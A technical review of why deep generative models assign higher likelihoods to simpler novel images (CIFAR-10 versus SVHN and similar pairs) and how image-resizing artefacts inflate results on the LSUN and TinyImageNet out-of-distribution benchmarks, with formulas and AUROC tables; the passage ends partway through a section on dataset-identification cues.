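Density models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and most of those trained on Fashion-MNIST assign higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to clothes. Researchers agree about the measurements but not about what has gone wrong. The model may have learned the wrong density. Density may be the wrong score for novelty, so even a perfect model would fail. Or it may be a mistake to expect any score to detect novel images without specifying what kind of novelty matters.

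If an AUROC of 0.05 comes from a defect in the model, better training might fix the defect. But if the problem is using likelihood as the score, even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could get 0.05.

### Dense regions that hold few samples

A Gaussian in many dimensions shows how an input can have a high density and still be unlike anything the distribution produces. The standard Gaussian in D dimensions has the log-density

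log p(x) = −(D/2) log 2π − r²/2

where r is the distance from the centre, so the density is highest at the centre. But r² is a sum of D squared values that average 1 each, which makes it close to D for almost every sample. With D = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, in a thin shell of radius √D ≈ 55.4. Fewer than one in 10⁴⁰⁰ lie within half that distance. Yet the density at the centre exceeds the density in the shell by about 0.72 bits per dimension.

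This happens because density is probability per unit of volume, and there is vastly more volume far from the centre than near it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) suggests that something similar happens with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN's house numbers would then lie in a dense region that holds little probability, outside the typical set (the region where samples fall).

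The Gaussian example shows only that this can happen. A flat grey picture plausibly lies at the "centre" of the photographs, but the example doesn't show whether house numbers also lie in such a region.

### Density depends on how the image is stored

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from a principle. With unlimited data, re-encoding the inputs without losing information should not change which of them count as anomalies. Density violates this principle. If f is an invertible re-encoding, then

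p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

so the density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and someone stores the square of every value, which is roughly how light intensity relates to the numbers in an ordinary image file. This divides the density at brightness x by 2x, making it five times as high at 0.1 and about half as high at 0.9. A uniformly dark image gains 3.2 bits per dimension over a uniformly bright one, three times Glow's gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although both images look the same as before. (The example is not Le Lan and Dinh's.)

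More generally, for any strictly positive density and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, they construct a re-encoding that makes the density of every input equal its score, changing only one coordinate. They also prove that a re-encoding can swap the densities of a chosen normal input and a chosen anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

One of their examples uses coloured pixels. About 99.9% of the pixels are nearly black and spread evenly over 1,000 units of colour space, while about 0.1% are white and lie within a single unit. Both groups have a density of about 0.001, so a density score cannot single out the white pixels, which a person would notice, and instead flags a rare shade of dark grey.

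These results rule out a guarantee, but they don't explain why the reversal favours simple images when likelihood is computed on ordinary pixel values. They also apply less well to discrete data such as image files, which store whole numbers from 0 to 255, because relabelling discrete values doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this but add that deciding which inputs to treat as identical can have an effect similar to changing coordinates. PixelCNN models assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values and still rank SVHN above CIFAR-10, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation.

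### The entropy of the novel set

An account that does predict the direction comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. For novel images from a distribution Q and a model P_θ, the average log-likelihood is

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

H(Q) is the entropy of the novel set, the average number of bits per image that the best possible code for Q would need. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits needed when the code comes from the model instead. Only the KL term depends on how well the model fits the novel images. The same identity holds for the familiar distribution P, so novel images get the higher average likelihood whenever

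H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P_θ) < H(P) + KL(P ‖ P_θ)

A model can assign novel images a higher average likelihood than familiar ones even when it fits the novel images much worse, if the novel images have low enough entropy.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem leave the relative size of the two terms to future work because entropy is hard to estimate in many dimensions. The Glow results from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough estimate. The number of bits a model uses to encode test images from its own dataset approximates their entropy, although it is strictly an upper limit. The number of extra bits used to encode the novel images with the model trained on the other dataset, rather than the one trained on their own, then estimates the KL term.

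| Bits per dimension | CIFAR-10→SVHN | Fashion-MNIST→MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images, under a model trained on them | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Novel images, under a model trained on them | 2.057 | 1.262 |
| Advantage of the novel images from lower entropy | 1.407 | 1.696 |
| Penalty because the model trained on the other dataset | 0.332 | 0.571 |
| Advantage that remains | 1.075 | 1.125 |

Both models penalise unfamiliar images, but the penalty is only a quarter to a third of the advantage those images gain from lower entropy. When the datasets swap roles, the novel images have the higher entropy, so entropy and the penalty both lower their likelihood. The reversal therefore occurs in only one direction.

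The identity concerns averages, and the two sets' likelihoods could overlap heavily even if their averages differ. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound on this overlap. If the average gap is μ and the log-likelihood difference between a random novel image and a random familiar one has standard deviation σ, the novel image has the higher likelihood with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². An average gap of four standard deviations would limit the AUROC to about 0.06.

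They also use the identity to explain why likelihood ratios work. Two models' average log-likelihoods on the same images contain the same entropy term, so subtracting one average from the other cancels it.

They concede a weakness in their claim that even a perfect model could fail. If photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 gives every house number a probability of zero. KL(Q ‖ P_θ) is then infinite, and no finite difference in entropy can offset it. Real models don't give house numbers zero probability, so poor fit may partly explain why they fail.

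### An error too small for training to correct

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the higher likelihoods entirely to poor model fit. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even after many draws. The true density of house-number images should therefore be zero, and a perfect model would reach an AUROC of 1.

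Zhang and colleagues also argue that if the two distributions overlapped, some images could come from either one, so no method could separate the datasets perfectly. A wrong model of the familiar images could also detect novel ones better than a perfect model. If p is the true density of the familiar images and q that of the novel ones, a model with density proportional to p(x)/q(x) misrepresents the familiar data but ranks images as well as any method can. Zhang and colleagues find these consequences implausible for photographs and house numbers.

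Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere. That is true, but if the noise is small, the density at an image far from every photograph is still extremely low, so the reply doesn't explain why models assign higher density to house numbers than to photographs.

A model can assign very inaccurate likelihoods to house numbers and still assign good ones to unseen photographs, because the error can have little effect on the photographs' likelihoods. An idealised model shows this. (The arithmetic below is not from Zhang and colleagues.) Suppose a model almost always draws from a good CIFAR-10 model, but draws from a good SVHN model with a tiny probability w. Encoding a house number then takes at most log₂(1/w) bits more than it would under the SVHN model alone. The penalty of 0.332 bits per dimension in the table comes to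 1,020 bits per image, which corresponds to w ≈ 10⁻³⁰⁷.

Nobody would ever see this model produce a house number, and no realistic set of test photographs could reveal the error. Yet the model would give house numbers about the same average likelihood as the real Glow did. Maximum-likelihood training uses only photographs, and reducing w would barely raise their likelihood.

Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that the density is wrong, at least if the datasets don't overlap. But although the model gives the house numbers far too high a density, it gives them negligible total probability, so the usual ways of judging a density model don't detect the error. This considerably narrows the dispute with Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. A tiny error is enough to give the house numbers some probability, and their low entropy then gives them a high likelihood.

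*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example of a much cruder error, in which a single Gaussian fitted to separate clusters of data has its highest density where data hardly ever occur.

A correct ranking doesn't prove that the density is right either. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, note that certain energy-based models, which learn a density without computing its normalising constant, do assign lower likelihoods to the novel images. They found in experiments that these models' densities could still be inaccurate on novel inputs.

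### Simple images and low local dimension

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses local intrinsic dimension to explain how a model can assign high density to images that it never generates. Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while staying in the region where the model concentrates its density.

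They illustrate this with two clusters in three-dimensional space. The main cluster is a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other is a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in two, and it contains a small share δ of the samples. The thread has the higher peak density whenever ε is less than σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the thread produces one sample in a thousand but has ten times the peak density of the sheet.

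Dividing a cluster's probability by its peak density gives a measure of its volume:

volume ∝ ε³ · (σ/ε)^dimension

Each lost dimension shrinks the volume by a factor of σ/ε, which is 10,000 in this example. Blurred digits on plain walls can presumably vary in fewer ways than photographs of frogs among leaves, so a model could give them a high density but almost no probability. If the novel images had more dimensions than the training images, a high density over their larger volume would give them a large probability, and the model would generate such images. That would explain why only simpler novel sets cause the reversal.

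Estimates of the datasets' dimensions fit this account. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, report 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 19 for SVHN using one method, and 11 and 7 respectively using another. But the two methods' estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and they describe whole datasets, while Kamkari and colleagues need the dimension of the model's density around each image.

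Kamkari and colleagues hold that the model can be wrong in a region of very small volume and still be good overall. To explain why that region contains images of house numbers, they rely on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that flows predict pixels from their neighbours. Their account therefore supplements the misestimation argument.

Their detector accepts an image as familiar only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high, and they report that it matches or beats the best methods using the same models. Bomatter and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive for the latest normalizing flows, because estimating local dimension with a flow requires the full matrix of derivatives, which has over nine million entries for each CIFAR-10 image.

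### Typicality tests

If novel images can be too likely, a detector can flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed does this. For a single image the score is

T(x) = | −log p(x) − Ĥ |

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images.

Likelihood varies far more among real photographs than among samples from a Gaussian, because a plane against a clear sky is much easier to predict than a frog among leaves. In 3,072 dimensions, the negative log-likelihood of Gaussian samples has a standard deviation of only 0.018 bits per dimension, so a gap of 1.075 bits would be easy to detect if photographs behaved the same way. When Bomatter and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, the most likely and least likely images both came from CIFAR-10.

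With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the novel set, testing for typicality instead of likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.790. With CelebA portraits as the novel set, it lowered the AUROC from 0.496 to 0.421, below chance. The portraits' likelihoods overlap heavily with those of the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so a portrait's likelihood tends to be closer to the average than a photograph's. The typicality test also gave simple CIFAR-10 photographs the highest novelty scores of all the images.

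Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem had anticipated this kind of failure. Typicality accounts for the entropy of the familiar data but not of the incoming data, so novel images can have an ordinary likelihood when their lower entropy offsets their poor fit.

DoSE (density of states estimation) applies the same idea to several statistics. For flows, it uses the likelihood and its two parts, the Gaussian term and the volume term, and measures how common each value is among the training images. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.802 on SVHN and 0.432 on CelebA with DoSE, only slightly better than with typicality.

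Zhang and colleagues object to using the typical set because many different regions contain most of a distribution's probability, and nothing in the detection task favours this one. The standard definition also concerns long sequences of independent samples, not single images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) tests whole batches, which reduces the random variation, but a system protecting a classifier has to decide about each image separately.

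### Ensembles and a result that did not replicate

WAIC, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, uses disagreement between models. Choi and Jang, with their co-author Alemi, proposed training several density models from different random starting weights and computing

WAIC(x) = mean of log p_i(x) − variance of log p_i(x)

with a low value marking an image as novel. The variance should be large for images unlike the training data, because nothing in training forces the models to agree about them.

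Neither Bomatter and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues could reproduce the perfect AUROC that WAIC's inventors reported on CIFAR-10→SVHN, and both got results below chance. In Bomatter and colleagues' plots, the variances for photographs and house numbers largely overlapped. They suggest that their newer flows give more stable likelihoods than the Glow models in the original work. If so, the original success depended on a particular instability of Glow. In the easy direction, SVHN→CIFAR-10, WAIC lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.745.

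The formula is also sensitive to units. Dividing the log-likelihoods by 3,072 to express them per dimension divides their variance by 3,072², so the correction nearly disappears.

### Two methods from 2026

Signal in the Noise, the method of Bomatter and colleagues described earlier, scores an image by its noise vector z instead of its likelihood. The Gaussian density of z depends only on its distance from the centre, so a z with a visible checkerboard can lie exactly in the typical shell. The method therefore tests two other properties of z. It uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to measure how far the 3,072 values depart from a bell curve. To detect repeating patterns, it computes how strongly each spatial frequency occurs in z and divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. The expected ratio is 1 for pure noise and higher when a few frequencies dominate. The method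 ranks each statistic against held-out familiar images and uses the higher rank as the novelty score.

This works on CIFAR-10→SVHN and also on CelebA→SVHN, where its AUROC is 0.986. On CIFAR-10→CelebA its AUROC is only 0.671, although that is the best result in the comparison. The method also responds strongly to changes in appearance. Its AUROC averages 0.85 across 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 photographs, so a high score on SVHN need not mean that it detects a change of subject.

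Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tried to correct the entropy difference directly. They first added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images only and measured likelihood with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01 (two to three of the 256 brightness levels). Noise at that level would have left the digits legible, so this is strong evidence that the smoothness of the SVHN images caused their high likelihoods.

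A real detector isn't told which images are novel, so Kim and Yoon use a second network to set the amount of noise. A ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet compares each image with the training images, and λ is the image's highest cosine similarity to any of them. Their method, SPEM, adds noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where α is a constant, and then computes the likelihood. This raises the AUROC on CIFAR-10→SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992.

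The density model contributes little to this result. The AUROC was 0.994 when Kim and Yoon fed the flow the noise without the image, and 0.995 when they used λ without the flow. In the noise-only version, the flow in effect measures the strength of the noise, which comes from λ. On all five pairs they class as hard, λ alone does at least as well as SPEM.

Kim and Yoon show that SPEM can improve on a weak similarity signal, though they do not claim to beat λ. With artificial similarities that had an AUROC of about 0.76 on SVHN→CIFAR-10, SPEM reached 0.816. But likelihood alone reaches 0.997 on that test, so the experiment does not show that the flow helps where likelihoods are reversed.

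### A detector of simple images

Reversing the sign of a score changes its AUROC from a to 1 − a, so an AUROC below 0.1 becomes one above 0.9. The table lists this reversed score alongside the results of Kim and Yoon, who used a residual flow for all the likelihood-based methods. "Shell typicality" measures how far an image's noise vector z lies from the shell of radius √D.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10→ SVHN | CIFAR-10→ CelebA | SVHN→ CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST→ MNIST | MNIST→ Fashion-MNIST |
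|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 | 0.880 | 0.979 |
| Likelihood, reversed | 0.974 | 0.365 | 0.003 | 0.120 | 0.021 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.994 | 0.770 | 0.969 |
| Shell typicality | 0.934 | 0.378 | 0.990 | 0.207 | 0.006 |
| Compressed-size correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.991 | 0.881 | 0.341 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
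| Similarity λ alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 |

On CIFAR-10→SVHN, the reversed likelihood, which mainly detects simple images, beats both typicality tests and the compressed-size correction. On CelebA it does worse than chance, and on random pixels it would fail completely.

Choosing whether high or low likelihood marks an image as novel requires the answer to only one yes-or-no question about the novel images. A researcher could easily make that choice after seeing the results and then justify it by arguing that overly likely images are atypical. A new method tested only with CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the novel set should therefore have to beat the reversed likelihood. A better design would fix the sign of the likelihood score in advance and include some novel sets that are simpler than the training set and some that are more complex.

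Zhang and colleagues prove that for essentially any score, some novel distribution has exactly the same scores as the familiar one, so detection is no better than guessing. For instance, if many familiar images are equally likely, a novel source could repeat just one of them and its output would have the same likelihood as the rest. Experimenters therefore have to say which novel datasets matter, and picking one because it is convenient leaves that choice to chance.

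In the Fashion-MNIST→MNIST column, Kim and Yoon's flow ranks most digits correctly, with an AUROC of 0.880, although they list this pair among the known failures. They enlarged the images to 32×32 pixels and copied the grey values into three colour channels. Either step, or the type of flow, could explain the result. The reversal therefore depends on more than the choice of datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found, when they introduced typicality, that results on the same pair vary drastically between models.

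### Why the reversal is rare in tables

Kim and colleagues looked for the reversal in tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements or categories. For each of 47 datasets, they trained a simple normalizing flow on half the normal rows and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. Likelihood averaged an AUROC of 0.858, higher than any of the 13 other detectors they tried. It fell below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where it scored 0.465. Eight of the other detectors also fell below 0.5 on yeast, so the anomalies there are probably just hard to find.

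Their formal definition makes the reversal look even rarer. Most other detectors must beat likelihood, and the smallest margin among them must exceed a threshold set at 0.3 or more, so a single detector that is only slightly better than likelihood rules a dataset out. The count of AUROCs below 0.5 is more informative, and so is the largest margin by which any detector beat likelihood on any dataset, which was 0.166.

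They explain the rarity partly by the number of features. Most of the tables have fewer than 100, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each feature gives the novel data a small entropy advantage, the total advantage grows with the number of features. To test this, they reduced images to smaller numbers of roughly independent components and trained flows on those. Going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10→SVHN from 0.231 to 0.314 and on CelebA→SVHN from 0.121 to 0.471. On SVHN→CIFAR-10 it lowered the AUROC from 0.992 to 0.852. All three results moved towards 0.5, which would also happen if the reduction had only removed information. The experiment therefore supports their explanation less than it first seems to.

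Their other explanation is correlation between features. The estimated intrinsic dimension is at most 2% of the number of pixel values in the image datasets, but 39% to 81% of the number of features in the four tables they list as examples. When features are less correlated, a flow has less opportunity to gain likelihood by predicting one value from its neighbours.

The design of the tests may matter as much as the data. In these tables, the normal rows and the anomalies come from the same dataset and share the same columns. Nobody has paired a complicated table with a simple one from another source, as researchers do when they test a model of CIFAR-10 on SVHN.

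## CIFAR-10 against cropped and shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images

Liang and colleagues tested their detector, ODIN, on several out-of-distribution sets they made from photographs of scenes and objects. These should be harder to tell from CIFAR-10 than house numbers are. But the original photographs were larger than CIFAR-10's 32×32 pixels, and reducing them to that size left traces that a detector can pick up without recognising anything in the picture.

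### How the sets came about

TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, has 10,000 test images in 200 classes, some of which, such as dogs and frogs, are also in CIFAR-10. LSUN (Large-scale Scene Understanding) has 10,000 test images of ten kinds of scene. Liang and colleagues made two novel sets from each collection's test images. For the "crop" sets they cut a 32×32 patch from a random position in every image, and for the "resize" sets they shrank the whole image to 32×32. They also shrank the 8,925 scene photographs in a third collection, iSUN.

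Cropping an image keeps its sharpness but leaves only a fragment of it, perhaps a piece of wall or sky, while shrinking it keeps the whole composition but loses detail. CIFAR-10 photographs are more like the shrunken images because they usually show a complete object.

Liang and colleagues measured this difference for CIFAR-100 using the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar images are within each dataset with how similar they are across the two. The cropped sets tended to be farther from CIFAR-100 than the shrunken ones, which they suggest is probably because a crop contains only local context. The more distant sets were also easier to detect. With a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN reached AUROCs of about 97% on the two cropped sets and 90% to 92% on the three shrunken ones. But this measure is based on differences between pixel values, so it doesn't capture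 whether the images show similar things.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, ODIN's AUROC was at least 98.2% on all five sets. On LSUN (resize), it cut the FPR95 from the softmax baseline's 33.6% to 3.8%. These sets became a common benchmark in later papers.

### What shrinking can leave behind

Suppose a program shrinks a photograph from 256×256 pixels to 32×32, so that each new pixel replaces an 8×8 block of old ones. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies one pixel from near the middle of each block and discards the other 63, while averaging would use all 64.

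This matters wherever the photograph has detail finer than a block, such as leaves, gravel or fabric. In the original, adjacent pixels are usually similar. After nearest-neighbour shrinking, adjacent pixels come from points eight pixels apart, so one may show a bright leaf and the next the shadow behind it, which makes the image look speckled. Slanted edges become jagged because each copied pixel lies wholly on one side of the edge or the other. Averaging would give the pixels along the edge intermediate shades and make it look smooth.

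Nearest-neighbour shrinking can also create patterns that were never in the scene, an effect called aliasing. If stripes repeat every nine pixels and a program keeps every eighth pixel, each kept pixel falls one pixel earlier in the stripe cycle than the last. The stripes in the small image then repeat every nine pixels, which correspond to 72 pixels in the original. This happens because an image can only represent patterns that repeat over at least two of its pixels, here 16 pixels of the original, and any finer pattern appears as a coarser one. The remedy is to blur away the fine detail before discarding pixels, which a good averaging method does in the same step.

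An idealised texture, in which every pixel varies independently with standard deviation s, shows how large the effect can be. Nearest-neighbour shrinking leaves the standard deviation at s, while averaging 64 pixels reduces it to s/8. The average squared difference between adjacent pixels is therefore 64 times as large with nearest-neighbour shrinking as with averaging. Real photographs are smoother, so the factor would be smaller, but a statistic that only compares adjacent pixels should still differ between the two images.

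### A smoothness score and two repaired sets

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, tried such a statistic. They noticed that the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images contained artificial noise, which they blame on a faulty resizing operation. To find out how much it gives away, they added up the squared differences between all neighbouring pixel values:

TV(x) = Σ (x_i − x_j)², summed over neighbouring positions i and j

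This is the image's total variation. Their novelty score is its distance from the average over the M training images x_m:

s(x) = | TV(x) − (1/M) Σ_m TV(x_m) |

The score involves no neural network. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUROC of 95.7% for the shrunken LSUN images and 90.5% for the shrunken TinyImageNet images, compared with 90.7% and 88.3% for an ordinary classifier's softmax score in the same paper.

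The score uses the absolute difference, so it flags both unusually smooth and unusually rough images. Its AUROC was 85.9% on SVHN, whose crops tend to be smooth. The score is a fairer control for CIFAR-10→SVHN than reversed PNG size (92.3%) because nobody has to choose its direction in advance.

Tack and colleagues then built replacements with a correct resizing function. LSUN (FIX) has 1,000 random images from each of LSUN's ten classes. ImageNet (FIX) has 10,000 images from a 30-class subset of ImageNet, excluding four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, including airliners and ambulances. On these sets the smoothness score drops to chance. Its 44.1% on LSUN (FIX) means the correctly resized scenes are slightly closer to CIFAR-10's average roughness than CIFAR-10's own test photographs are.

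The next table gives AUROCs for the original shrunken sets and their replacements. Rot is a detector whose network learns to recognise how many quarter turns a photograph has been rotated, and Rot+Trans adds sideways and vertical shifts. CSI, the paper's own method, learns to match altered copies of the same photograph while keeping rotated copies apart.

| Detector | Class labels in training | LSUN (resize) | LSUN (FIX) | TinyImageNet (resize) | ImageNet (FIX) |
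|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | No | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
| Rot | No | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| Rot+Trans | No | 92.8% | 81.6% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| CSI | No | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| Softmax baseline | Yes | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| CSI | Yes | 96.3% | 92.1% | 96.2% | 92.4% |

Repairing the images reverses the ranking of Rot+Trans and the softmax baseline. On the original sets, Rot+Trans leads by two points on LSUN and six on TinyImageNet. On the repaired sets, it trails by six points on LSUN and slightly on ImageNet.

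The softmax baseline lost only three points and one point. The network's confidence may have depended less on the damage because measuring roughness does little to help it tell frogs from trucks. The baseline still reached 87% where the smoothness score is useless, so it must respond to something besides total variation.

Resizing may not explain the whole drop, because the repaired sets also contain different pictures. For example, ImageNet (FIX) draws on 26 classes and TinyImageNet on 200.

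ODIN does no better than the softmax baseline on the repaired sets. Cho, Seol and Lee (2021), in *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection*, report AUROCs of 83.2% for ODIN and 84.3% for the baseline on LSUN (FIX), and 87.7% and 88.0% on ImageNet (FIX). The network or the tuning, rather than the repair, could account for much of ODIN's lost advantage. The network was different from those of Liang and colleagues, and ODIN also trailed the baseline on SVHN, which had not changed, by 85.8% to 89.9%.

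### The same scenes, shrunk four ways

Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) ran a cleaner experiment in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, varying only the shrinking method. They shrank the same 10,000 LSUN test images with four methods from Pillow, an image library. Three of the methods (bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos) compute weighted averages over many pixels and differ in the weights. The fourth is nearest-neighbour, which they consider closest to the LSUN (resize) benchmark.

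They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and compared four novelty scores: the softmax baseline, energy, the Gram-matrix score, and their own score, AMP. The Gram-matrix score checks, at each layer, whether pairs of features occur together about as strongly as they do in training images. AMP uses a modified network that takes a random training image and the difference between it and the image being tested. The more the predictions vary with the choice of training image, the higher the novelty score.

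| FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| AMP | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

With nearest-neighbour shrinking, the Gram-matrix score classifies fewer than 2% of the scenes as in-distribution and looks like the best detector by far. With bicubic shrinking, it classifies 49% as in-distribution and does worse than the softmax baseline. The scenes are the same, so the whole difference comes from how the program chose or averaged pixels. The score measures which features occur together, which describes texture well, and speckle is a texture that CIFAR-10 photographs lack. This would explain why the score depends so heavily on speckle.

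Every score gets worse when the aliasing goes, but for the other three the change is about three to seven percentage points. Measured by AUROC, the softmax baseline falls only from 94.0% to between 91.6% and 92.4%. (The energy score's AUROC for nearest-neighbour shrinking, given as 98.4%, is probably a misprint. With an FPR95 of 28.6% the highest AUROC arithmetically possible is 98.6%.)

The damage matters more when CIFAR-100 is the ID set. The energy score accepts 52% of the scenes after nearest-neighbour shrinking and 81% to 85% after the other methods. The Gram-matrix score accepts 39% and 76% to 78%, respectively. A CIFAR-100 classifier makes low-confidence predictions on many of its own test images, so once the speckle is gone, its detectors have less information to separate the scenes from CIFAR-100 images.

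Any of the averaging methods could still make the novel images differ in sharpness from the CIFAR photographs, even if neither set contains aliasing, because the CIFAR photographs were also shrunk, possibly by a different method, when the tiny images collection was made. The three methods gave similar results, which suggests that such differences matter little for these four scores.

### Three Gaussians on pixel values

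Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, asked how little a detector needs to know to pass these tests. Their baseline is a density model so simple that it barely deserves the name. On the plainest reading of their short description, it fits a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values v of each colour channel in CIFAR-10:

p(v) = w₁ N(v; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂ N(v; μ₂, σ₂²) + w₃ N(v; μ₃, σ₃²)

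Here N is a Gaussian density, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to one. An image's likelihood is the product over all its pixel values, and a low likelihood marks it as novel.

The table sets its average precision beside the figures that Liang and colleagues report for a DenseNet, with novel images as the positives.

| Novel set | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Three Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (resize) | 94.0% | 99.2% | 99.77% |
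| iSUN | 93.1% | 98.8% | 99.21% |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 92.4% | 98.5% | 99.03% |
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 93.8% | 99.1% | 96.84% |
| LSUN (crop) | 93.1% | 97.8% | 58.06% |

On all three shrunken sets, a detector that uses a few numbers per colour channel does slightly better than ODIN with a 100-layer network, even though Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images from each novel set.

If Ahmed and Courville used the whole test sets and counted novel images as positives, random guessing would score 50% on the four sets of 10,000 images and 47% on iSUN. The four high scores would then be well above chance, and the 58.06% on LSUN (crop) only slightly above it.

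When Ahmed and Courville instead held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn and used it as the novel set, the baseline's average precision had a mean of 11.17%. Chance is 10%, because each class supplies 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. The mixture can detect images from another collection but is almost useless for detecting an unfamiliar kind of object within the same one.

The mixture may detect the shrunken images by their unusual brightness values. If it treats pixel values separately, shuffling an image's pixels leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the model cannot respond to jagged edges or speckle as such. Nearest-neighbour shrinking copies the brightest highlights and darkest shadows unaltered, whereas averaging would have pulled them towards the middle, and a surplus of extreme values would lower the likelihood. Running the mixture on LSUN (FIX) would be a simple way to test this guess.

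Aliasing from the final shrinking step cannot explain the 96.84% on TinyImageNet (crop), because Liang and colleagues cropped those patches without shrinking them. Some other difference between the datasets must make them detectable, perhaps contrast or colour.

### Why the LSUN crops escape

Ahmed and Courville inspected the LSUN crops and found that most are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture. No CIFAR-10 class looks like this, so the crops are probably the easiest of the five sets for a person to tell apart from CIFAR-10.

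They give the explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues gave for SVHN, that the images have a similar average to CIFAR-10's but a smaller spread. The figure of 58.06% suggests that only some of the crops get a high likelihood for this reason. If every crop had been likelier than every photograph, average precision would have been about 31%, the lowest possible value when the two sets are equally large. Many plain, mid-toned crops probably get a very high likelihood, while others, such as very bright or very dark ones, get a low one.

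Ahmed and Courville then tried a different statistic, "edge energy", which is the total strength of an edge detector's response to an image. Treating low edge energy as a sign of novelty gave an average precision of about 87.5% on the LSUN crops.

They did not test the same rule on the shrunken sets, where it would probably have failed because aliasing adds edges. They chose edge energy, and whether high or low values would mark an image as out-of-distribution, after looking at the crops. The result shows that an easily measured property separates this set from CIFAR-10, so a high score on this set is weak evidence of recognition. It does not provide a single trivial detector for all five sets.

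### Naming the dataset an image came from

Computer-vision researchers had known for years that image datasets differ in recognisable ways. In a test called "Name That Dataset", Torralba and Efros trained a support vector machine on simple image descriptors from 12 well-known datasets, and it identified the source of an image far more often than chance. They attributed this to differences in subject, photographic style and framing.

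Later collections are larger and less deliberately composed, but networks can still tell them apart. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) starts from an experiment by Liu and He, whose network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of images drawn from three web-gathered collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp), where chance is 33.3%. Twenty human experts scored 45.4%, and a network with just 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. A network that small is unlikely to be better than the experts at interpreting the pictures, so Saleknia and Sabokrou looked for a cue that people overlook.

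They suspected the original size of the images. The three collections have different typical sizes, and every image has to be resized to 224×224 before it enters the network. To isolate the traces of resizing, they shrank each image to 224×224, enlarged it back to its original size and subtracted the original. The difference, called the residual, is what the resizing destroyed. They then trained networks of three designs on 10,000 residuals from each collection, and trained other networks on the normal images.

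| Network | Normal images | Residuals only | Images resized in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.21% | 88.46% | 70.91% |
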